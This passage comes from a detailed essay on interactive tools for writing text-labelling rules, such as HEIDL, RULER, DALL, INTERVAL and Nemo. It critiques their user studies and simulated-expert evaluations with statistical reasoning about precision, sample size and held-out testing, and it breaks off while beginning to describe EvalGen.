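The experts' rules were precise but missed most of the sentences about communication. The best expert's recall was 39%, which with an F1 of 0.55 implies a precision of about 90% or more. Average recall was only 21%. The RulesLearner paper's introduction reports a better recall of "88.64%", but this is the average's relative gain over the less experienced engineer's 11%. The test set was also small for such a rare label. About 6% of the contract sentences concern communication, so if the test contracts were typical, they contained about 70 such sentences, and the best expert's rules found fewer than 30 of them.

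The LSTM was a reasonable baseline for 2019, but this comparison put it at a disadvantage. Of the nine contract labels Sen and colleagues tested, it did worst on Communication. It also had only the text, whereas the rules used dictionaries that people had built by hand. Some of the rules' advantage may therefore come from human knowledge added before the review began. Sen and colleagues acknowledged that newer language models such as BERT might be more accurate, but did not test them.

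Models that read contracts have changed a lot since then. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 large language models on finding 41 categories of clause. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), six models picked the missing clause from four options in 119 recent contracts and were right 87% of the time. Language models can also write the rules themselves, as in RuleChef. These tasks differ too much from HEIDL's to compare scores directly, but an LSTM from 2019 is no longer a fair measure of what a machine can do alone.

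### What the experts knew

All the training contracts came from IBM, so the program could learn rules that reflect IBM's drafting habits rather than general features of contracts. An expert who has read other companies' contracts may recognise the difference. The third rule in the table of examples required the future tense, which is common in contracts, but present-tense sentences can also concern communication. Participants dropped the tense predicate, and the rule's recall rose by 5% while its precision stayed at about 75%. Sen and colleagues do not say how much this edit helped on the test contracts.

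The weakest expert's rules scored 0.78 on the training sentences but 0.11 on the test contracts. She said she had not worked with the Communication label before, and the researchers suspect she relied mainly on the training scores, which were always on the screen. Another participant told them, "To me trust is numbers!" Four people are too few to separate the effect of domain knowledge from other differences between them, but the gap between her two scores is a good reason to show reviewers results on held-out data.

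### When a sensible edit disturbs the rest

Adding a rule to HEIDL's final set can create new labels but cannot remove existing ones. The effects of editing a trained classifier are less predictable, as Simone Stumpf and colleagues at Oregon State University found in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues, 2008). In their experiment, students helped a program sort emails from the energy company Enron into folders. The program highlighted the words behind each prediction, and the students could add or delete keywords or give them more weight.

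The researchers recruited 43 students and obtained usable logs from 30. They compared each student's classifier with one that learned from the correct folders but received no keyword feedback. The feedback improved accuracy for 60% of the students. Its effects ranged from a 54% improvement to a 46% decline. Students who took more time between emails tended to get better results.

After each edit, the program marked in red every email whose predicted folder had changed. Twelve students complained about what the researchers call a "wall of red", in which a small change to one keyword, even a sensible one, could move most of the inbox. This happened mainly because the classifier had started with only 50 emails in five folders, so each new piece of information could shift its boundaries dramatically. The same thing happened when the researchers gave it only correct labels. With 50 training emails,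 one classifier recognised many messages that belonged in the "Systems" folder, but after the 51st it recognised almost none. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only after about 70.

How a program uses an edit also matters. In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) collected suggestions from 13 people on printed emails and tried two ways of building them into a classifier. One turned the suggestions into constraints, such as requiring a suggested word to count in favour of a folder. With keyword suggestions, this method was about 5% less accurate on average than learning from the corrected folders alone. Some suggestions repeated what the classifier had already learned, such as "enron" for the folder "Enron News". Others forced it to set its remaining weights badly.

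The second method used people's keywords to label unsorted emails and added the ten clearest cases to the training data. With the same suggestions, this improved accuracy for 11 of the 13 people. A reviewer cannot tell from a suggestion's wording which of these effects it will have.

Even an edit that improves the score on one set of texts may not help on new ones. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 people with machine-learning experience to improve a classifier of film reviews. Each person went through 56 words one at a time, deciding whether the classifier should use each one. The screen showed how each choice would change F1 on a set of labelled reviews. Average F1 on those reviews rose from 0.767 to 0.807, but on held-out reviews it fell from 0.774 to 0.763, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

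A score no longer gives a fair estimate of how well edits work once people have used it to choose those edits. HEIDL's preview had this weakness because it used the training sentences. Later tools such as RuleEdit and Editable XAI also preview the effects of edits, but the edits still need a separate check on held-out texts. For a contract classifier, those texts should include contracts from companies that are not in the training data.

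## RULER: turning a labeller's highlights into suggested rules

RULER, which Megagon Labs released in 2020, starts from a single text in which a person marks the words that matter, whereas HEIDL learned from 28,000 labelled sentences before it suggested any rules. RULER uses programming by demonstration, in which a person works through an example and a program writes code to handle similar cases, much as a spreadsheet can infer a formula from a few filled-in cells. Evensen, Ge and Demiralp (*Ruler*, 2020) wanted to help experts such as doctors, who can often explain why a text deserves a label but cannot turn the explanation into code.

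### From highlights to candidate rules

The paper's main example is an Amazon review that begins "This book was so great!" The labeller considers it positive and highlights "book" and "great". RULER lets people group words that they regard as interchangeable for the task into lists called concepts. This labeller already has a concept for items, containing "book" and "electronics", and one for praise, containing only "wonderful". The labeller adds "great" to the praise concept, links "book" and "great" to show that they belong to the same sentence, and clicks "positive".

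RULER turns these actions into a rule that labels a review positive if "book" and a praise word occur in the same sentence. It then generalises the rule, and can replace a word with the whole list it belongs to or change where the words must appear. It also recognises names of people and places, so a labeller who highlights a singer's name in a YouTube comment may get a suggested rule about any person's name.

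To decide which candidates to show, RULER gives each rule r a generalisation score, the product of the sizes of the sets in its conditions:

G(r) = |S₁| × |S₂| × … × |Sₙ|

Here S₁ is the set of words that can satisfy the first condition, and so on. If a single word or a requirement about word order counts as 1, the three candidates in the paper score as follows:

| Candidate rule for "positive" | Calculation | Score |
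|---|---|---|
| Contains an item word and a praise word | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| Contains an item word and, later, a praise word | 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 |
| Contains "book" and a praise word | 1 × 2 | 2 |

The labeller sees the candidates with the highest scores and accepts or rejects each one.

All three candidates in the table omit the link that the labeller drew. Given the review "The book fell apart. Delivery was great.", the demonstrated rule abstains because the two words are in different sentences, but the candidates all label the review positive.

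The score cannot detect this, because RULER computes it only from the lengths of the word lists, without looking at any texts. Adding "cheap" to the praise words would raise the top score from 4 to 6, whether or not reviewers use "cheap" as praise. The label isn't part of the formula either, so if the labeller had clicked "negative" by mistake, RULER would have suggested the same conditions in the same order as signs of a negative review.

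A high score is a poor guide to how many texts a rule will label. The rule "contains a praise word" scores only 2, although it covers every review that the top candidate covers and many more. Adding a condition narrows a rule but raises its score if the condition's list has more than one word. This fits the team's stated preference for rules that use more of what the labeller highlighted.

A program with access to labelled texts can rank rules by how often they are right. *PaTAT* (Gebreegziabher, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for researchers who sort texts into themes. Like RULER, the tool builds patterns from a person's annotations, but it starts with the pattern that has the highest F1 on the texts labelled so far. It then keeps adding whichever pattern most improves the combined F1, up to a total of five, and the researcher can promote or remove patterns. RULER could have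 ranked its candidates in a similar way, because it asks for a small set of labelled texts at the start, but those texts would then no longer give an independent check on the suggestions.

### How the labeller can check a rule

Only the rules that the labeller selects enter RULER's Snorkel model, so the labeller is responsible for keeping bad rules out. To judge a rule, the labeller can read its wording and check its results on the development set, the labelled texts that developers consult while building a classifier.

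RULER's suggestions panel lists the rules, but the figures for each rule appear in a separate panel only after the user has selected it. This is awkward because users have to approve a rule that seems reasonable before they can see how it performs. HEIDL's experts could see a rule's precision before they approved it. RULER users can at least reverse the decision easily. According to the project's documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, they can deactivate a selected rule, and the model's scores update with every addition or deletion.

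A small development set gives only a rough estimate of a rule's precision. Suppose the set has 200 texts and a rule covers ten of them. If the rule is right on nine, its measured precision is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. The figures also become too high when people keep using them to choose rules, as happened with the film reviews in Wu and colleagues' experiment. RULER partly guards against this by testing the final classifier on separate texts, and only when the user requests it. The documentation advises users to do so sparingly.

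After each text, RULER shows the labeller the text that the current model is most uncertain about. This helps the labeller find gaps and conflicts among the rules, but it is less likely to bring up a text that several bad rules confidently mislabel.

### Ten programmers, two tools

Evensen and colleagues compared RULER with writing rules by hand in Python for Snorkel. They recruited ten data scientists with an average of 12 years' programming experience. Each had 30 minutes to detect spam among YouTube comments and 30 minutes to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using RULER for one task and Snorkel for the other. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of tools with tasks.

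The pilot study included a third tool, BabbleLabble, which turns explanations in ordinary English into rules. The researchers dropped it because participants struggled to phrase their reasons in sentences it could parse.

For each person and tool, the researchers took the set of rules that scored best on the development set at any point in the half hour. They trained a simple classifier on the labels from those rules and tested it on 400 other texts. This was fair to both tools, but it hides any harm from bad rules that people accepted later in the session.

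| Measure | Better on average | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | RULER | 0.49 |
| Precision | RULER | 0.85 |
| Recall | RULER | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | Snorkel | 0.32 |
| Ease of use | RULER | 0.03 |
| Ease of learning | RULER | 0.10 |
| Expressiveness | Snorkel | 0.05 |
| Overall satisfaction | RULER | 0.12 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the tools were equal. Ease of use is the clearest result in RULER's favour, but it needs some caution because, if there were no real differences and the eight tests were independent, at least one would still have a p-value of 0.03 or lower about 22% of the time. The result on expressiveness is more consistent than its p-value suggests, since the test statistic of zero means that nobody rated RULER as the more expressive tool.

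RULER can express fewer kinds of rule than handwritten code, but it could have produced 72% of the rules that people wrote by hand. The exceptions included rules that called a ready-made sentiment program, counted how often a word occurred, or measured the length of a text. RULER therefore cannot produce Rubrix's rule that comments of fewer than five words are harmless. Four participants preferred RULER, two preferred Snorkel, and four said that it depended on the task. People favoured RULER for quick work with many specialist keywords, and Snorkel when they had more time.

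### Why ten people cannot show that two tools are equally good

Evensen and colleagues conclude that RULER makes labelling easier without reducing model quality, but their study is too small to show that quality doesn't suffer. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that a non-significant difference can mean either that there is no difference worth caring about or that the study was too small or noisy to detect one.

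Researchers can tell these apart with an equivalence test. They first decide how large a difference would matter, say 3 points of F1. They then run two tests, one to rule out a loss of at least that size and one to rule out a gain of at least that size. They can call the tools equivalent for practical purposes only if both tests succeed.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of ruling out a given difference when the true difference is zero. If each person uses both tools, a study needs about 14 people to rule out a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large, and 35 to rule out 0.5.

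Suppose the gap between each person's two scores in the RULER study has a standard deviation of 10 F1 points. A study of ten people could then reliably rule out only differences of nearly 10 points or more, and ruling out a 3-point difference would take about 96 people. The design probably made the gaps noisier, because each person's two scores came from different tasks, and one task may be harder than the other. RULER may well match hand-written rules, but the study would probably have missed a moderate loss in F1.

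### The people RULER was meant for

Evensen and colleagues chose programmers as participants because a fair comparison with Snorkel requires people who can write code. They acknowledge that RULER's use by non-programmers remains to be studied. Non-programmers could do better or worse with it. A doctor might know much better than a data scientist which words are informative in a medical record. But programmers are used to thinking about what a condition will match besides the example in front of them, which is the main thing RULER's users have to do.

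The closest evidence comes from *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), in which 37 people without programming experience, mostly undergraduates, built filters to remove unwanted comments from videos about gun control. Everyone tried three methods for 15 minutes each: labelling examples, writing rules by filling in a form, and describing unwanted comments to the language model GPT-4. The rule tool suggested similar phrases and spelling variants but, unlike RULER, didn't derive whole rules from highlights. The researchers tested each filter on 100 comments that the participant had labelled beforehand.

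The participants' rules were about as precise as their instructions to the language model, and about 10 points more precise than the classifiers trained on examples, but their recall was 23 points lower than the language model's. The average participant wanted to remove 35 of the 100 test comments, so the rules missed about eight more of these than the language model did. The rules' recall rose throughout the 15 minutes, but their precision did not improve, because people tended to add new rules instead of tightening the ones they had.

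One participant tried to remove personal attacks on organisations by requiring a phrase from a list of attacks and another from a list of organisations, but the rule didn't capture who was attacking whom. A RULER candidate that requires "book" and "great" has the same problem, because both words can appear in a review that doesn't call the book great. Wang and colleagues also found that people could often see why a rule had made a mistake without being able to fix it.

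Non-programmers can thus write fairly precise rules in 15 minutes, at least about comments they understand well. This experiment did not test whether they can pick the good rules from a list of plausible suggestions.

### DALL adds a language model

Later systems extended RULER's approach. TagRuler, which Choi (2021) helped to develop, suggests rules for labelling words and phrases within a text. *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines suggestions from a language model with rules that people can build without code.

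Before designing DALL, its developers showed RULER and three other labelling tools to five people with research or engineering experience. The five found RULER less of a burden than writing code. One objected that it shows a single text and some summary statistics, which makes the overall effect of the rules hard to grasp. Another said that going through examples one at a time is slow when a task needs many rules. DALL therefore displays all the texts as points on a map, coloured by their current labels, and lets the user open any of them.

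A labelling rule in DALL consists of sets of phrases, a mapping from those sets to labels, and a method for reaching a single answer. In the paper's example, the user wants to know whether the text "I do not agree with Smith being president" favours or opposes Smith. The user puts "agree with" in a set of supporting phrases and "not" in a set of negations. Support maps to "favour", and a negation followed by support maps to "against". Both mappings fit this sentence, but DALL gives priority to the longer one, so the phrase counts as "against". The method in this example takes the label of the phrase nearest to Smith, so the answer is "against". To label a whole text, DALL can take a majority vote among the phrases and abstain on a tie.

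Once the rules have run, DALL can highlight texts for review: the 10% on which a trained classifier is least certain, the 10% on which the rules disagree most, or all those on which every rule abstains. With 10,000 texts, each 10% selection contains 1,000, so the user still has to choose among them. None of these selections is designed to find texts that the rules and the classifier confidently get wrong, so a user who wants to catch those has to look at other points on the map too.

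The language model examines the selected texts, recommends a label with a reason, and proposes more phrases for the user's sets. It also drafts complete rules in the same format that people use, so a user can inspect them in the same way as their own. The user decides what to add and can correct individual labels, but cannot see or change the instructions given to the model. Users can apply suggested phrases and rules with one click, which saves work but makes it easy to accept them without checking.

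### What the DALL evaluation measured

Li and colleagues divided 36 people into four groups of nine. One group labelled texts individually in a tool called Doccano, another wrote rules for Snorkel, and two used DALL. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 Turbo label the texts without human help.

On 370 restaurant reviews, DALL's final accuracy was comparable to that of Doccano and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and clearly better than Snorkel's. As in the RULER study, "comparable" deserves caution, because by Lakens's figures, ruling out even a large difference between two separate groups takes about 28 people in each.

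The other task used 10,000 Twitter posts from Sentiment140, each labelled as positive or negative. DALL reached 85% accuracy much faster than the alternatives, and faster still for the group that could reuse its rules from the restaurant reviews. Hand labelling had little chance of keeping up if unlabelled texts counted as errors, as they did during the first half hour of the restaurant task. A Doccano user would then have needed 8,500 correct labels to reach 85%, which takes about 19 hours at 8 seconds per text. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, so its results are weak evidence of how DALL would compare with current models.

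In a further experiment, 18 of the participants sorted news articles into four subjects using DALL with rules alone, with rules and the selection of texts for review, or with both of these and the language model. Accuracy rose with each addition, and the language model also saved time. Participants said they could often follow its suggestions and correct labels in batches.

All 36 participants had a computer science background, and a few still found it hard at first to understand how to set up a rule. The study therefore didn't test whether people who can't code, who would need DALL most, can use it to label text. Li and colleagues mention the danger of relying too much on a language model's labels, but they report only accuracy, time and usability ratings, not how many wrong suggestions people accepted. They also had no group in which DALL applied every suggested rule automatically, so people's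 review of the suggestions may have contributed little to the gain from adding the language model.

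## INTERVAL: whether to spend an expert's time on rules or examples

DALL's users can write rules and correct individual labels in any proportion, but an expert with one free hour has to decide which to do more of. Karamanolakis and colleagues studied this choice with INTERVAL, a system in which an expert answers questions about both rules and texts, all counted against one budget. In their experiments, combining the two did clearly better than labelling texts alone. However, the expert was simulated and answered every question from the correct labels, so the results are a poor guide to what a real person would achieve in an hour.

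### One round of questions

INTERVAL starts with 20 labelled texts per category, a large pool of unlabelled texts and no rules. It first sorts the unlabelled texts into clusters of similar ones. Each round then has six steps:

1. Train two models. The "teacher" combines the votes of the rules accepted so far. The "student", which is the classifier the user wants, learns from the hand-labelled texts and from the teacher's labels.
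2. Pick a text from a cluster in which the student's predictions are uncertain.
3. Ask the expert for its label.
4. Search for rules that match this text and predict the label the expert has just given. A rule may combine up to three features. It must cover at least 100 unlabelled texts and be right on at least 75% of the labelled texts it matches.
5. Ask the expert about the most precise of these rules. In the main experiment, INTERVAL asked about at most one rule per text.
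6. Add the new label and any accepted rule, and train again.

In practice, INTERVAL goes through ten texts before it retrains. Steps 1 to 3 alone are a form of active learning, in which a program chooses the texts that a person labels. This was INTERVAL's main competitor.

The program needs the expert in step 5 because it has so few labelled texts. On Yelp reviews, it started with 40 labelled and 30,360 unlabelled texts. A rule that covers 1% of reviews matches about 304 of the unlabelled texts but, on average, less than one of the 40 labelled ones, so its measured precision may depend on a single review. Ranking by measured precision also favours lucky rules. If 100 candidates are each right 70% of the time and each match five labelled texts, about 17 will have a perfect score and top the list.

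### A rule with a language model inside it

One review in the paper reads "I have been to this restaurant 3 times. I won't go back". It is negative but contains no negative adjective that a keyword rule could use. INTERVAL adds "Overall, the experience is ___" to the review, and RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, predicts words for the blank. The prediction "terrible" gives the candidate rule "if the model completes the sentence with 'terrible', label the review negative". Such a rule can cover reviews that have no words in common. Without rules of this type, INTERVAL's average F1 fell from 82.8 to 79.7.

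The expert sees this rule next to the review that prompted it. That helps because the review shows what the completion means in practice, and the expert has already read the review to label it. Karamanolakis and colleagues expect this to make rules quicker to judge, though they did not time anyone.

However, the wording of the rule is easy to misread. The condition holds whenever "terrible" is among the model's ten most likely completions, even if "wonderful" comes first. An expert who thinks the rule means that the model sums up the review as terrible will overestimate the rule's precision, and seeing a single clearly negative review will not correct the mistake.

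### Results with 100 questions

The team tested INTERVAL on six datasets: spam in YouTube comments and text messages, sentiment in film and Yelp reviews, question types (TREC), and news topics (AG News). The student used text representations from BERT, a language model from 2018. The scores are therefore dated, but the comparison between the methods is still informative.

| What the classifier learned from | Average F1 |
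|---|---|
| The starting labels (20 per category) | 68.0 |
| The starting labels and 100 more texts, best method | 76.1 |
| The starting labels and rules written by experts, best method | 76.8 |
| INTERVAL, with questions about rules only | 78.2 |
| INTERVAL, with 50 texts and 50 rules | 82.8 |
| Correct labels for all training texts | 88.0 |

Most of the remaining gap to full supervision comes from one dataset. On TREC, which has six categories, INTERVAL scored 66.6 against 90.3 for full supervision. On the other five datasets, it came within 3 points of full supervision.

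INTERVAL averaged 76.2 with ten questions, slightly more than the best example-only method reached with 100. After 250 labelled texts, that method reached 79.9, still below INTERVAL's 81.1 after 50 questions.

The effect of the expert's approval is less clear. When the team extracted rules in the same way but used them without review, the average F1 was 77.5. When the expert reviewed only rules, INTERVAL scored 78.2. The set-ups differ in other ways, so the 0.7-point difference does not isolate the effect of approval, but it suggests that even a reviewer with access to the correct labels added little by judging rules alone. The large gain came from combining accepted rules with newly labelled texts.

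Asking the simulated expert about more rules per text soon stopped helping. Average F1 was 83.0 with up to two rules per text but 82.1 with up to five, because the extra candidates were often redundant or less accurate. For a news article about India's prime minister, the expert accepted "prime minister" as a sign of world news but rejected "international", which also appears in business news.

### Precision before coverage

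A reviewer often has to choose between a broad rule that is sometimes wrong and a narrow one that rarely is. To find out which matters more, Karamanolakis and colleagues took rules that experts had already written, trained classifiers on random subsets of them, and repeated this in more than 1,000 configurations per dataset. They then looked for the weight w that best predicted the final classifier's F1 from the precision and coverage of the combined rules:

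predicted F1 = precision^w × coverage^(1 − w)

Precision had a larger weight than coverage on every dataset, from 0.54 on AG News, where the two mattered almost equally, to 1.00 on text messages. For YouTube comments, where the weight was 0.80, a set of rules with 90% precision and 40% coverage has a predicted F1 of 0.77, while a set with 70% precision and 80% coverage has 0.72, even though it labels twice as many comments. Precision may matter more partly because the student can extend correct labels to similar texts by itself but cannot identify which of its training labels are wrong.

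Boecking and colleagues rank rules differently when their system, Interactive Weak Supervision, can keep only a limited number. They discard rules with an estimated accuracy of 70% or less and score the rest by (2 × accuracy − 1) × coverage, a formula they derive for rules whose errors are independent. The link rule for YouTube spam, with 90% precision and 12% coverage, scores 0.096, slightly below the 0.100 for a rule with 75% precision and 20% coverage. The link rule looks preferable based on INTERVAL's results, but those results concern whole sets of rules and may not apply to single ones.

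### How expensive a rule can be

The main comparison assumed that judging a rule takes as much effort as labelling a text. The team also looked for the highest price at which asking about rules still paid off, given a fixed budget worth 100 text labels:

| Dataset | Highest price of a rule, in text labels |
|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 9 |
| Film reviews | 8 |
| YouTube comments, text messages, AG News | 4 |
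| TREC questions | 2 |

The average is 5.2, so the paper's claim that rules are worthwhile when a rule takes up to nine times as long as a text holds only for Yelp, where ten texts and ten rules did at least as well as 100 texts. On TREC, rules were worthwhile only if each took no more than twice as long as a text.

Timings from real people suggest that simple rules take much less time to judge than this. In Boecking and colleagues' experiment with nine people, judging a keyword rule took 8.3 seconds on average for product reviews, against 10.3 seconds for labelling a review. For film reviews, which are longer, it took 6.0 seconds against 24.3. Judging a rule took longer than labelling in a similar study with photographs, where a rule was a group of similar images. Judging a group took 8.8 seconds and labelling a single photograph 4.1, a ratio of about 2.1. INTERVAL's rules, with up to three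 conditions and a language model's completions, are harder to judge than a keyword, and nobody has published timings for them.

### An expert with the answer key

INTERVAL's simulated expert accepted a rule if it correctly labelled more than a set share of all the unlabelled texts it covered. The team tried shares of 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%, but the paper does not state which one produced the main results. Since every candidate rule covered at least 100 texts, each answer relied on at least 100 correct labels hidden from the learning program, but used no more of the budget than a single label.

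Karamanolakis and colleagues say they used a simulation because a definitive test with subject matter experts would have been too expensive. Simulations are common in this research because they let a team repeat each experiment ten times with different starting texts, which would be impractical with a group of doctors. They measure how much correct answers help, but they don't test whether people can supply those answers.

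A person may tire and answer the hundredth question worse than the first, while the simulated expert answers every question equally well. People also misread conditions, as with the "terrible" rule. INTERVAL's order of questions could also cause anchoring, where the first answer a person sees influences their own judgement. After labelling a review negative, the expert immediately sees a rule that also labels it negative, because INTERVAL proposes only rules that agree with the label just given. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people made more mistakes after seeing an incorrect machine label, which is a reason to expect some similar effect here.

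The simulation makes example labelling look better than it is, too, because people make mistakes. The people who labelled texts for Boecking and colleagues got about 2% of the product reviews and 9% of the film reviews wrong. But each of those mistakes affects only one text, whereas a bad rule mislabels many.

### How many matches a reviewer has to read

Without an answer key, a reviewer can judge a rule by its wording or read some of the texts it matches. Suppose the rule is right 70% of the time and the reviewer reads five random matches, judging each one correctly. The probability that the rule is right on all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. For ten matches, it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If one of the five is the text that prompted the rule, only the other four are informative, and the probability for five rises to 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

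Ten perfect matches may look like a sensible standard, but it also eliminates good rules. A rule with 90% precision passes that test only 35% of the time. Allowing a few errors makes the test fairer, but then the reviewer has to read more texts:

| Matches read | Errors allowed | Rules with 70% precision accepted | Rules with 90% precision rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 17% | 41% |
| 10 | 0 | 3% | 65% |
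| 10 | 1 | 15% | 26% |
| 20 | 3 | 11% | 13% |
| 50 | 9 | 4% | 2% |

If a project wants rules with 90% precision and regards 70% as too low, the last two columns are over-reliance and under-reliance. They reflect chance alone, for a reviewer who never tires or misreads. (The standard itself is debatable. The simulated expert in Interactive Weak Supervision accepts rules from 70% upwards.)

Reading 20 of a rule's matches takes about as long as labelling 20 texts, and INTERVAL benefited from rules only when each rule took less than half that time. A reviewer therefore cannot get close to the simulated expert's accuracy by sampling and still expect the advantage that the simulation found. But the texts the reviewer reads can be added to the training set as labelled examples, and a reviewer who knows the language well doesn't need to read 20 reviews to see that "unwatchable" suggests a negative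 review. The sampling problem is worst for rules whose wording gives little indication of the correct label, which are also the rules for which a second opinion is most useful.

### Experiments with real reviewers

The nine people who tested Interactive Weak Supervision usually answered within a few seconds, so they can't have read many of the matching texts and probably judged most rules by their wording. They could also answer "I don't know" or mark an answer as uncertain, which made it count half as much.

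Under the instructions, participants judged only whether a rule was better than random, which is a lower threshold than the simulated expert's 70% and easier for a person to apply. They accepted words such as "atrocious" and "unfunny" as signs of a negative film review, but also "reason" and "decent", which on their own give little indication that a review is negative.

Even so, the rules were a good use of these people's time. On product reviews, 200 answers about rules produced a classifier as good as one trained on about 600 texts chosen by active learning. At the average speeds above, answering about the rules took 28 minutes and labelling the texts took 103. On film reviews, the rules took 20 minutes and active learning took more than six and a half hours, because it needed over 1,000 texts.

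A second human experiment gives a less favourable picture. Hsieh, Zhang and Ratner (2022), in *Nemo*, describe a system that selects a text and has the user write a rule by clicking on a word in it and choosing a label. Nemo picks the texts that are most likely to inspire a useful new rule. In most of the experiments, a simulated user chose a word whose rule was right at least half the time, but the team also recruited 15 people with a basic knowledge of machine learning. Each tried two methods on Amazon reviews and gave 30 answers per method, so that five people used each one. The scores are accuracies averaged over the whole session:

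| Task for the user | Average accuracy | Median time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Write a rule from a text chosen by Nemo | 0.747 | 14.4 s |
| Write a rule from a random text (Snorkel) | 0.667 | 16.2 s |
| Accept or reject a suggested rule (Interactive Weak Supervision) | 0.597 | 6.7 s |
| Label a text chosen by active learning | 0.588 | 12.5 s |

Per answer, judging suggested rules helped about as much as labelling texts, but took roughly half the time. Writing rules helped much more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to suggested rules, because a reviewer could have judged about 64 suggestions in the seven minutes that 30 answers took with Nemo. Thirty answers may also be too few for Interactive Weak Supervision, whose human users caught up with the simulated expert only after about 100. With five people per method, small differences are not meaningful, but rule writing's lead is large.

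Hsieh and colleagues also found that rules tend to be less accurate on texts unlike the one that inspired them. "Funny" is praise in a film review, but in a food review it may describe an odd taste. Nemo therefore restricts each rule to texts similar to its source. This lowers coverage but raises precision, and it improved results by 11% on average. INTERVAL applies an accepted rule wherever it matches, so an expert judging "funny" next to a film review would have to think of food reviews unprompted.

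When the team lowered the minimum accuracy of the simulated user's rules from 70% to 50%, Snorkel's results dropped sharply while Nemo's remained fairly stable. A ranking of methods based on a very accurate simulated expert may therefore change with ordinary reviewers.

PRBoost (2022) had people judge rules closer to INTERVAL's. It finds texts on which the current classifier makes large errors, has a language model propose rules for them by filling in templates, and asks people to accept or reject each rule. Karamanolakis and colleagues cite it as evidence that experts can give useful feedback on such rules. They could not include it in their comparison because its public code repository was still empty in August 2024.

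### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has changed estimates of how useful rules are, mostly without testing reviewers. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how many hand-labelled texts it takes before adding rules stops improving a classifier. The number was below 200 for four of six older benchmarks. The six include film reviews, Yelp, TREC and AG News, all of which INTERVAL used, so a modest amount of hand labelling may have been enough for the tasks INTERVAL was tested on.

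On harder tasks, rules remained useful for longer. They still helped at 1,000 labelled texts when the task was to sort bank customers' queries into 77 categories or products into 31. For unfair terms in online contracts, a classifier that also used rules was still 5% ahead when all 200 available labels had been used. A law graduate student on the team had written those rules after looking at 24 examples. The advantage of rules can be even larger on industrial tasks. In *Snorkel DryBell* (2018), matching the rules took about 12,000 hand labels on one task and 80,000 on another. All these figures are based on numbers of labels and leave out the hours that people spent on the rules.

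Writing rules and labelling examples have also both become cheaper to automate. *Applying LLMs to Active Learning* (2025) found no substantial difference between classifiers trained on GPT's labels and those trained on "human" labels, but the human labels were again the datasets' correct answers. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) generates rules automatically and reports labelling costs of $0.005 to $0.13 per 1,000 texts with GPT-4.1. At these prices, the expert's time is by far the most expensive part of the process, and it may be better spent checking labels and rules than producing more.

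The recent studies provide the least evidence on how well people check machine suggestions. In *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), three of the paper's authors each reviewed 50 machine-written rules for telling similar categories apart. They saw up to five examples from each category and up to three misclassified texts in each direction, which is better evidence than most tools provide. They approved 87.3% of the rules on average, but nobody measured how accurate the approved rules were, so the approval rate doesn't show whether the reviewers relied too much on the machine. The paper recommends approval by domain experts when the stakes are high.

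Reviewers' own impressions are a weak substitute for such a measurement. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people wrote labelling instructions for a language model without access to correct labels. Those who reviewed 10 texts per round were more satisfied with their performance than those who reviewed 50, and felt more strongly that their instructions were improving. The table of sampling errors shows that 10 texts are a poor basis for that confidence. In *HEPHA* (2025), a study of image labelling, 9 of 14 participants endorsed being able to edit suggested rules. Generating the rules took about 45 seconds per round, which INTERVAL's budget does not include.

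A direct test would give experts the same number of minutes and randomly assign them to label texts, judge suggested rules, or do both. Li and colleagues came fairly close to this with DALL, but none of their groups only judged suggestions. The test could borrow a method from *Beyond Labels* (2026), which measured how long crowdworkers took to rank words by sentiment or pick one word from a set, then chose questions by how much information they yield per second. A rule tool could do the same with rules and texts, as long as it also measured how often the answers were wrong.

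## EvalGen: standards that change while people apply them

INTERVAL's simulated expert applied the same standard to every question, but real reviewers may not have a settled standard when they start. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, describe EvalGen, a tool for writing pass-or-fail checks on a language model's outputs. They found that grading outputs changed people's standards for a good output, an effect they called criteria drift.

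A check might require that a product description contain no links. Sorting outputs into good and bad is text classification with two categories, and a check acts as a rule that labels failing outputs "bad".

### How EvalGen builds its checks

The developer starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria in plain language from the prompt, and the developer can edit, delete or add to them. The developer also chooses whether to check each criterion with Python code or a language model. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks per criterion, since any one of them may implement the criterion incorrectly or crash.

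While EvalGen runs the candidate checks, the developer grades outputs thumbs up or thumbs down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches the grades, as long as it does not fail too many good outputs. A report card then shows how well the chosen checks agree with the grades.

EvalGen also picks which outputs the developer grades. It treats an output as suspicious if it fails checks that most outputs pass, and alternates between the most and least suspicious outputs so that the developer sees both good and bad ones. In a test with 16 grades, choosing outputs at random gave very uneven results over ten trials. Alternating did better, but so did always choosing the most suspicious output or always choosing the least suspicious one.

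EvalGen users give each output a single grade, which saves time but loses information. A thumbs up implies that the output meets every criterion, so a candidate check that fails the output is probably wrong. A thumbs down doesn't show which criterion the output failed, so if a medical summary is bad because it names the patient, a word-count check that happens to fail the summary still gets credit for catching it. Four of the nine people who later tried EvalGen wanted to grade each criterion separately.

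### Two measures and one score

An output fails if it fails any of the chosen checks. Shankar and colleagues use two measures for the whole set:

- "Coverage" is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail. This is recall for the label "bad", and has nothing to do with the coverage of a labelling rule.
- The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that the checks fail.

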